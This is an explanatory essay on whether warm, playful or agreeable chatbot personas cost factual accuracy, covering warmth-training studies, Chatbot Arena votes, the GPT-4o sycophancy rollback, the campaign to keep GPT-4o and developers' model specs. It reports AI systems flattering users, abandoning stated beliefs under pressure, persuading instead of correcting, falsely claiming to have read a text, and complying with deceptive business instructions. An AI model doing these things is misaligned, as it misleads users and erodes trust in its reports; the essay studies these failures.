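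The warm models also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. Another version of each model learned to answer directly in mathematics, firmly when a user was wrong and warmly when giving emotional support. All three scored higher on MASK than the versions that were warm throughout.

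Both versions were trained on the same questions, so a mismatch between those questions and the tests can't explain why their results differ. The paper's title says empathy is not to blame, but this result suggests that constant warmth still makes a model less likely to stand by what it has said. The firm replies may also have helped, because they gave the second version practice in contradicting users.

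In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a model for warmth using reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, rather than fine-tuning. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run with one small model, but it is consistent with the Oxford experiment.

The finding about sad users has less support. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to more than 1,600 questions. On TriviaQA, the remarks lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points before warmth training and 5 points after, and DeepSeek-R1's by 4 points before and 1 point after. Warmth training didn't consistently make these models more sensitive to emotion. Before warmth training, Llama's accuracy fell further on medical reasoning, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred emotional users to crisis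 services instead of answering.

### Instructions and newer models

Instructions to be warm had equally uneven effects in Shi and colleagues' tests. The Oxford instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%, but an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the model its highest TriviaQA score of any prompt they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Oxford instructions raised the score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65% but lowered the score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. The researchers think the long prompt may have helped Llama reason through the mathematics.

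These results suggest that warmth doesn't affect accuracy the same way in every case, so a business that tests a friendly prompt on one kind of question can't assume the result holds for another.

All the models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and leading models have improved greatly since. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Prompting them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic. But seven of them then failed significantly more often to acknowledge feelings or views that deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe.

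*FIGS* measures how models treat users, not how many facts they get wrong, so it doesn't replicate the Oxford result. It does suggest that newer models still have trouble being both kind and candid, at least when they have only a short prompt to guide them. In a smaller test with four of the models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them too cold.

### Personas and playfulness

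A persona is a character a model plays, such as a cheerful tutor or a grumpy detective. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small models personas that varied in agreeableness. Nine of the models were more sycophantic with more agreeable personas, and the correlation was very strong (0.87) for Llama 3.1 8B. The other four didn't show this pattern. One of them, Qwen 3 0.6B, was sycophantic with every persona, so it had no room to get worse. Another, GPT-OSS 20B, was less sycophantic with more agreeable personas.

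This supports the idea that agreement is the harmful part of a friendly style. If so, a persona could be lively, rude or eccentric without the same risk, as long as it doesn't try to please. But the experiment measured sycophancy, and a model can get facts wrong for many other reasons.

None of these experiments tested a playful or humorous style. The Oxford rewrites were caring and informal, but GPT-4o had no instruction to make jokes. We therefore can't use the 7.4-point increase to estimate the effect of a humorous style, and these experiments don't show whether playfulness itself reduces accuracy.

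A warmer style might not make a model less accurate, since a playful chatbot can still disagree with users, for example by teasing one who thinks the Earth is flat. But jokes and anecdotes give it more chances to make things up, such as a witty line wrongly credited to Mark Twain. A test would also have to separate jokes from claims. If a chatbot answers a question about Waterloo correctly but jokes that Napoleon lost because he forgot his sandwiches, a strict grader might mark the answer wrong.

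### Short answers and confident ones

The Oxford experiment provides some evidence on brevity, because the cold replies were concise as well as unemotional. Cold training made Llama-70b more accurate and left the other two models' accuracy about the same. But the training changed length, directness and emotion together, so we can't tell which of these helped Llama-70b.

Across all replies, longer ones had slightly fewer errors, by about 0.3 points for every extra 100 characters. That may partly reflect the marking, since a longer reply had more chances to include the right answer somewhere. A test that failed any reply containing a false claim could show the opposite, so whether brevity improves accuracy depends partly on how the test counts errors.

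Many of the warm models' errors didn't sound confident. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, one replied that "many believe" he did and that there was "no definitive proof", then cited declassified documents in support. A user could come away with a false belief even though the model didn't quite state it. The Oxford grader marked each answer only as correct or incorrect, so its results can't show whether warm models were more hesitant or more confident when they were wrong.

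A better experiment would rewrite the same replies in several styles, changing one thing at a time. One set could be playful, one brief, one more confident, one warm with plenty of disagreement, and one warm without it. The experiment would also need a control set that GPT-4o paraphrased without changing the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewrites with cold ones, and Shi and colleagues compared them with untouched replies, so neither shows how much of the effect comes from the rewriting itself.

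## Why some users prefer a playful or error-prone chatbot

In August 2025, thousands of people protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. They wanted GPT-4o back, although it made more factual errors than GPT-5 in OpenAI's own tests.

The protesters may have wanted something in GPT-4o other than its errors, which they either accepted or never noticed. Votes between anonymous answers show which reply people like on a quick reading. Reactions to product changes show what some people miss after months of use, though only the most committed tend to speak up. Experiments are the best way to find out what people respond to, because they can change one feature of a reply and keep the rest the same, but they usually last only a few minutes.

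### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents, so the site gives each model a strength, written β (beta), and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes:

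chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally strong chatbots each win half the time, and a gap of 1 in strength gives the stronger chatbot a 73% chance of winning.

Voters comparing two chatbot answers have no answer key. If the answers give different years for a battle, a voter can look up the year or just choose the answer that reads better.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. Their method, which they call style control, adds four features to the formula: the length of the answers and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature is:

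z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An extra 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (|z| = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (|z| = 0.02). Each feature's coefficient, γ (gamma), measures how much that feature influences voters. The chance of winning now depends on β_A − β_B + γz.

Suppose A's answers have 600 tokens, B's have 200, and A wins 60% of the votes. The ordinary formula would rate A about 0.4 higher than B. With these lengths, z is 0.5. If the length coefficient fitted to votes across the whole site were 0.8, length alone would account for that 0.4, and style control would rate the two models equally.

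LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, which moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length mattered much more than formatting.

A later Arena analysis also covered emojis and tone, using a Google model to label how positive each reply sounded. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except "negative". Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had typed requests like "Roast me" and preferred a chatbot that played along.

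Both analyses are observational, so they can't prove that users voted for answers because they were longer or more cheerful. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case style control underestimates the model's quality.

Style control also doesn't check facts. A short, plain, false answer can still win if the voter believes it, so even an adjusted Arena score doesn't measure accuracy.

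### The chatty version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the site wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons. The public version did worse in LMArena's tests than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

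In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the model's name included the word "Experimental" and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta hadn't mentioned that the results didn't apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score has an advantage even if the versions are all equally good. With 27 equal versions, chance alone would put the top score about two standard errors too high.

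The researchers also trained a model on data from the site. As the share of that data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, so they have an interest in the dispute. Still, their result fits with what happened to Llama 4 in showing that developers can learn what voters like and supply more of it.

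None of this shows that voters like errors. The two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style, and the votes don't show which one made more factual mistakes.

### An update that testers liked

OpenAI had a similar problem the same month. On 24 April 2025, it began rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

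The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

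By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, and the next day it started to restore the model's previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and described this as manipulation rather than refinement.

The users who liked the update in testing and those who complained were probably mostly different people, so we can't conclude that anyone changed their mind. But the episode shows that a model can get good ratings from users and still have a fault serious enough for its maker to withdraw it within days.

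OpenAI's first explanation for GPT‑4o's sycophancy, given in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That seems right, because people can click a thumbs-up within seconds but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad. If they never find out, the thumbs-up stays in the data.

At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether a model could launch. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when users reacted well.

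### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had held that position for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

GPT-4o lasted six more months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its reasons were that newer models had controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The 0.1% is apparently a share of all users, including free users who couldn't select GPT-4o, so the share among those who could was probably higher.

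GPT-4o remained available to software developers after it left ChatGPT on 13 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The campaign also continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a supporter's proposal that October for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, which the supporter compared to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. By then, OpenAI was due to withdraw the oldest developer version on 23 October.

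Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of the campaigners' English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

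| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11.4% |

These are the views of people who cared enough to join a campaign. They come from 6,270 accounts, which posted an average of about ten times each. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what campaigners wrote and don't measure what ChatGPT users in general want.

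Part of the protest had little to do with style. Lai found demands for rights or a say in the decision in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The first group had only 31 posts, so the exact figure is uncertain. But people angry about losing a choice might have protested even if the two models had sounded alike.

Wu's categories don't include factual accuracy. Someone who praised GPT-4o's replies in a post might have found them kind, clever or correct, so we can't use the table to count the people who thought about errors.

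### Experiments with agreeable answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that human raters sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, an early sign of a risk in training models on people's ratings.

Raters can miss errors even when nobody is flattering them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked ordinary raters, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a "concerning bias" in how these judges rated answers with factual errors.

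The largest recent experiments concern personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by comparing 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

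Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant saw only one kind of reply. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the agreeable reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

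| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, people rated the agreeable chatbot's quality about half a point higher, a modest difference. The chatbot had a larger effect on their opinion of themselves.

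The first experiment varied warmth and agreement separately. Half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, whether or not they took the user's side. Friendly wording made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to whether people would use the chatbot again. Participants did respond to whose side the reply took, so developers may be able to make a chatbot warm without making it agree. Cheerful replies won more often in Arena's votes, but Arena didn't assign tone at random, and some of those replies may have been more agreeable or better.

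It is less clear how much people like flattery in ordinary use, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), says that one chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A chatbot that condemns people whatever they did is unappealing, and it would sometimes have been wrong. Users might have shown a smaller preference for the agreeable chatbot, or none, if the alternative had been fair-minded.

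The experiments also tested moral judgements rather than facts, and someone who likes being told they were right to skip a wedding may still want to be told the correct dose of a medicine.

### What people say they value

Some users talk to a chatbot for the conversation itself. One wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune, that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as warmer, like a friend, and asked for it back as an option. These conversations may contain few factual claims, so a model that does badly on a test of obscure facts can still seem reliable to someone who uses it mainly for company.

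Role play depends on a consistent character. Some people named their version of GPT-4o, and one of them wrote of the model that replaced it, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A falsehood inside an agreed fiction isn't a hallucination, and a chatbot that kept breaking character to correct the story would be bad at role play.

The supporter who wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights also valued its sense of humour, writing after a live video conversation that it could follow jokes and changes of tone. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.3 Instant release notes that problems with tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks. Someone who finds a high-scoring model dull or awkward may therefore be noticing a real fault that the scores don't reflect.

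In creative work, an unexpected answer can be useful even if it is wrong. A copywriter who asks for twenty slogans needs only one good one and can throw the rest away. One user Lai quotes called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business", and OpenAI says some subscribers wanted it back partly for help with creative ideas.

But creative users can also care a lot about accuracy. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a writer who used GPT-4o to critique fiction. The writer praised GPT-4o for noticing symbolism and irony, and complained that GPT-5 had hallucinated twice in one session and pretended to have read the story. Another user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock*, thought the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Both preferred the older model partly because they found it more reliable, though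 their experience may not match the models' average error rates.

Many people also dislike refusals and lectures. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was still working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, and campaigners objected to interventions like this.

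A model can frustrate users by refusing to discuss a sensitive subject or by admitting that it doesn't have the answer, but these are different behaviors. Someone who complains about preachy replies doesn't necessarily want guesses, and a developer who responds by making the model less hesitant in general could unintentionally increase hallucinations.

Users may also tolerate errors when little is at stake, as when a chatbot gives the wrong year for a film in casual conversation. Wu's categories don't include this reason, so there is no count of how many campaigners had it in mind.

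### People who knowingly accept errors

It is surprisingly hard to find someone who says plainly that they would accept more false statements in exchange for a nicer chatbot. One post in Lai's study comes close: "I don't care if your new model is smarter." But the writer was complaining that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and deflected blame. A less intelligent model can still be accurate, so the post isn't quite saying that errors are acceptable.

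The supporter who praised GPT-4o's humour also wrote that benchmark scores are worth little compared with understanding people in real time. He was clearly willing to accept worse performance on benchmarks, but he didn't say how many mistakes he would tolerate, or on which subjects.

Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their clinical notes. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. Two-thirds of the students still called them helpful as a first draft, and the quality of the notes generally held up. Because the students could revise the drafts, the study is evidence that people can find imperfect output useful when they can correct it. It doesn't show that they would accept the same omissions in a finished note.

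### Informed choice or unnoticed errors

On one view, people who prefer a warmer but less accurate chatbot are making a reasonable choice. They know that chatbots make mistakes, they have used the model for months, and they are better placed than a test maker to decide what they need. The people who missed GPT-4o had also used its replacement, so they could compare the two. Someone who wants company in the evening may have little use for a model that scores better on questions about contract law.

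The other view is that people can't take account of errors they don't notice. In OpenAI's test on typical ChatGPT prompts, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims and 9.6% of the faster GPT-5 model's contained an error, a difference of about one claim in thirty. If errors are independent, a user would have to check about 1,400 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At ten claims a day, that would take about nine months. Hardly anybody does this, so even people who have used both models for a long time may not know which one is wrong more often.

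People notice immediately when a reply is cold. A user comparing two chatbots can therefore give a lot of weight to style and almost none to accuracy without deciding that style matters more.

Even a user who suspects an error may not get it corrected. Axios mentions a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model often responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of correcting itself. A user who wasn't sure of the facts might reasonably give in and come away trusting the model more.

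In the *Science* experiments, participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who thinks a flattering reply is an honest assessment isn't choosing flattery over honesty. This is probably the best evidence for the second view, although it comes from disputes between people rather than factual questions.

Attachment makes users' preferences harder to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the campaign for GPT-4o could itself be a sign of a problem. But this argument needs care, because it could be used to dismiss praise for any product people love. Someone can be attached to a chatbot and still have good reasons for using it.

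Both views are probably right about different people. The users who asked to be roasted got what they wanted, and nothing about the exchange was hidden from them. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an invented medical reference probably hasn't knowingly accepted the error. The campaign for GPT-4o must have included both kinds of users, but we can't tell from their posts how many there were of each.

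### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct way to test whether users knowingly accept errors would be to point the errors out. Participants would first choose between a warm answer containing a false claim and a plain, correct one. The researchers would then mark the false claim and ask them to choose again. People who had noticed the error and chosen the warm answer anyway would mostly stay with it, while people who had missed the error would have a reason to switch.

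The experiment should also include a warm answer that is correct. If most people prefer it to the other two, they want both warmth and accuracy, and their earlier choice of the warm, false answer did not show a preference for falsehood. Without this option, researchers could conclude that people are willing to be misled when they only like a friendly tone.

Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, but they didn't test this. They told each participant whether the chatbot had been set to agree or disagree at the end of the live chat, after they had collected the ratings. They could easily have tested the idea by asking the same questions again after this explanation.

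Other tests could use people's ordinary behaviour:

| Test | If people accept the errors | If people miss the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to estimate how often their favourite model is wrong | Their estimates are about right | Their estimates are much too low |
| Offer a warm model and a more accurate one, with both error rates shown | Many still choose the warm one | Most choose the accurate one |
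| Record which model people use for each task | They choose the warm one for chat and the accurate one for medical questions | They use the warm one for both |

The last test is the weakest, since people may use one model for everything out of habit. Combining it with the first test would be more informative. A user who has a realistic idea of the error rate and still asks the warm model about medicines has made a choice, even if it is a bad one.

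Researchers could also study the more than 2,000 contests involving the chatty Llama 4 that LMArena has published, with prompts, answers and votes. They could check the facts in both answers and count how often the voter chose the less accurate one. If voters did so mainly when an error was hard to spot, that would favour the second view. If they also chose answers with obvious errors, and these were mostly in jokes and stories, many of them probably knew they were choosing the less accurate answer.

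## Deciding how much accuracy to give up for style

People have to choose a chatbot before anyone has run those experiments. The right choice depends on the use, since the same kind of mistake can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. Comparing two personas for a particular use requires five things, and a leaderboard can help with only one, the error rate.

1. List the factual claims the chatbot will make, including ones outside its main purpose. A companion chatbot is mostly for conversation, but some users will ask it about their medicines.
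2. Estimate how often each persona gets such claims wrong. The test should use the same search tools as the finished product. It should also include messages like those of real users, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that emotional remarks and false beliefs widened the accuracy gap.
3. Estimate how often someone would act on an error without noticing it. A tester could put known errors into some answers and count how many of them trial users catch.
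4. Put a price on the harm, including harm to other people. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating an elevator's weight limit is more dangerous than understating it.
5. Estimate what the style is worth to the user. Someone who would pay £5 a month extra for a playful version, and gets 100 answers a month, values the style at about 5p an answer.

### A pub quiz and a medicine dose

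Suppose a playful persona gets 17% of its answers wrong and a plain one gets 10% wrong. This example uses invented values throughout. If people are equally likely to act on either persona's errors, and the errors do equal harm, the playful persona is the better choice only if:

extra enjoyment per answer > 0.07 × chance that someone acts on an error × cost of that error

| Use | Chance that someone acts on an error | Cost of the error | Extra harm per answer | Extra enjoyment per answer |
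|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising for a pub quiz | 50% | £0.20 | 0.7p | 5p |
| Cooking from a recipe | 40% | £2 | 5.6p | 5p |
| Checking a medicine dose | 30% | £2,000 | £42 | 5p |

In the quiz, an error loses the team a point, which they value at 20p. In the kitchen, an error spoils some ingredients. The £2,000 for a wrong dose is an average over many errors that do little harm and a few that put someone in hospital.

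The playful persona is easily the better choice for the quiz, and the plain one is better by a huge margin for the dose. The cost of an error determines both results. It is 10,000 times higher for the dose, while the chance that someone acts on an error is fairly similar. The error rates hardly matter in either case. For the quiz, the playful persona would still be worth using if it made 40 percentage points more errors than the plain one. For the dose, it would be the wrong choice even if it made only one point more, since the extra harm would still be £6 per answer. It would also be the wrong choice if users caught 99% of the errors.

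The exact error rates matter only for the recipe. If the gap were 5 points instead of 7, the extra harm would be 4p and the playful persona would be the better choice. But measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 2,200 questions for each persona, or somewhat fewer if both answered the same ones. The two options are within a penny or so of each other, so that much work isn't worthwhile, and the cook may as well pick the one they like.

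The formula assumes that tone doesn't affect whether people act on an error. If jokes made users more careful, they might act on 50% of the playful persona's errors and 90% of the plain one's. The playful persona would then cause 8.5 harmful errors per 100 answers and the plain one 9, despite the plain one's better accuracy. If jokes made users more trusting instead and the percentages were reversed, the playful persona would cause 15.3 harmful errors and the plain one 5. Trust is a particular concern with agreeable chatbots, which people in the sycophancy experiments often described as objective. There is no comparable evidence about playful ones.

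Evaluators should count refusals separately from errors. If the plain persona makes fewer errors only because it declines to answer more often, its users also miss some correct answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A model that answers when it is 10% sure and one that waits until it is 90% sure could both be consistent with it. OpenAI does ask for more caution when the stakes are high, and gives incorrect medicine doses as an example of a harmful mistake.

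Only an explicit instruction can override OpenAI's rules against lying, flattery and factual errors. Warmth is a "guideline", which the context of a conversation alone can override. This puts accuracy ahead of tone, but expressing uncertainty is also only a guideline, so a persona meant to sound confident could drop "I think" and "I'm not sure" without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI forbids its models to tell white lies. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model shouldn't promise that she will. But it may invent government statistics for a satirical article, because a user who asks for satire doesn't expect them to be true.

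Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly distinguishes sincere assertions, which present a claim as true, from performative ones, such as lines in a role play. Both sides understand that a performative assertion doesn't express the speaker's own view. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. They require Claude to assert only what it believes, express the right amount of confidence, and avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements.

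Anthropic gives an example of being kind within these rules. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't necessarily tell the owner that nothing could have been done. It can point out that things look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time.

Honesty in this sense doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can sincerely repeat a mistake. The rule about confidence is the most relevant to hallucinations because it requires the model to show when it is unsure.

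OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what a business may tell a model to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and Fred may tell a user who asks that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and personality, and Claude can avoid confirming which model it is, but it must never deny being Claude. Anthropic also forbids businesses from having Claude give users false information that could deceive them, though Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes complies with such instructions.

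OpenAI's models don't always follow its rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several of them in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short prompts that covered honesty, accuracy, tone and the other text-based rules. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution that these scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use. They don't report results for different personalities.

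According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises and to add a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

### Personality settings

In September 2026, OpenAI listed seven personalities for ChatGPT: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Quirky is playful, with jokes and odd metaphors. Users can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm, and the use of emoji, headings and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* connects these controls to the protests over GPT-5's colder tone.

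OpenAI says that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do. The company makes the same claim about the warmth and enthusiasm controls, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. But OpenAI's help page on personalities gives no error rates, so users can't check whether Quirky is as accurate as Efficient.

The sample answers on that page show how style could affect accuracy, since an amusing detail can add a factual claim that a plainer answer wouldn't contain. The Efficient answer to whether ants farm fungi is that several species do, with a brief explanation of how. The Quirky answer adds that ants were already doing it "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". That is doubtful, because biologists date the start of ant farming to about 66 million years ago, around the time the dinosaurs died out. This is only one example, so it can't establish an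 error rate.

The closest published test is the part of the warmth experiment that used a system prompt instead of retraining. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. ChatGPT's personalities may work similarly, since OpenAI called a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2's default tone a "Personality System Prompt Update". But the experiment used older models and told them to be caring rather than playful.

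*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits in successive models and found that ChatGPT's default personality had changed about twice as much as Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers think many users keep the default. If so, the developer's choice of tone affects far more people than the optional personalities do. OpenAI adjusted the tone of its default models again in February, March and May 2026, so an accuracy test from January may no longer apply.

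### Who should decide

The case for letting users choose is that adults already choose their own company and entertainment. People pay for horoscopes and tall stories, and someone who enjoys a chatbot's nonsense about raccoons playing tennis harms nobody. A developer can't easily tell how much each of its millions of users values such a conversation.

Both companies accept much of this argument. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for models to follow instructions from users and developers. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make risky decisions about their own lives, although Claude may express concern.

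The argument for trading accuracy for style is weaker when a mistake would harm someone other than the user. If a landlord asks a playful chatbot how to install a gas heater, he enjoys the conversation, but his tenants bear most of the risk. If he considers only the risk to himself, the playful persona will look like a good choice even when it isn't. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

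Some users also need more protection than others. The warm models in the Oxford experiment lost the most accuracy when users were sad, so the people who most want comfort from a chatbot may get the most errors. OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Neither users nor businesses can override its rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Even a careful adult can't make an informed choice of personality without knowing the error rates. Developers could fix this by publishing each personality's error rates on everyday questions and on medical ones. Users could still choose the personality they prefer, and they would know how much accuracy they were giving up.

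For entertainment, the user should probably decide how much accuracy to trade for style. For questions about medicine doses and gas heaters, it makes more sense for the developer to insist on accuracy whatever the persona, because an error could do great harm, possibly to someone who never chose the chatbot. But making every persona plain would spoil many quizzes to prevent errors on a few serious questions. Refusing those questions has drawbacks too, and Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

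### Keeping the style and the facts

One way to ease the conflict is to change tone by topic. ChatGPT already does this for some tasks. If a user with the Friendly personality asks for Python code, ChatGPT writes the code without the usual chattiness. Some experimental evidence also supports this approach. Models that Shi and colleagues trained to be warm about feelings and firm about facts were more honest under pressure than models that were warm throughout.

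The difficulty is recognizing serious questions. Suppose that one in every 100 questions to a playful quiz companion is about a medicine dose. With the invented values used earlier, the playful style gains 4.3p per quiz question after subtracting the harm, or about £4.26 over 99 questions, but loses about £42 on the dose question. A chatbot that is always playful therefore does more harm than good. One that switched to the plain persona for dose questions would have to recognize about 90% of them to break even.

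Even that standard may be too low. The calculation weighs many people's small pleasures against a serious injury to one person, and plenty of people would reject that trade.

A chatbot can also make it obvious when it is joking, for example by giving the plain answer first and then the joke. This fits both companies' rules, which allow falsehoods that nobody is expected to believe. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a falsehood told for a joke be harmless and that the truth come out within a few minutes. That would suit a chatbot well, because users may leave before a longer joke is over. But none of these sources tests whether users notice when a chatbot is joking, and a label doesn't help someone who later sees the joke copied without it.

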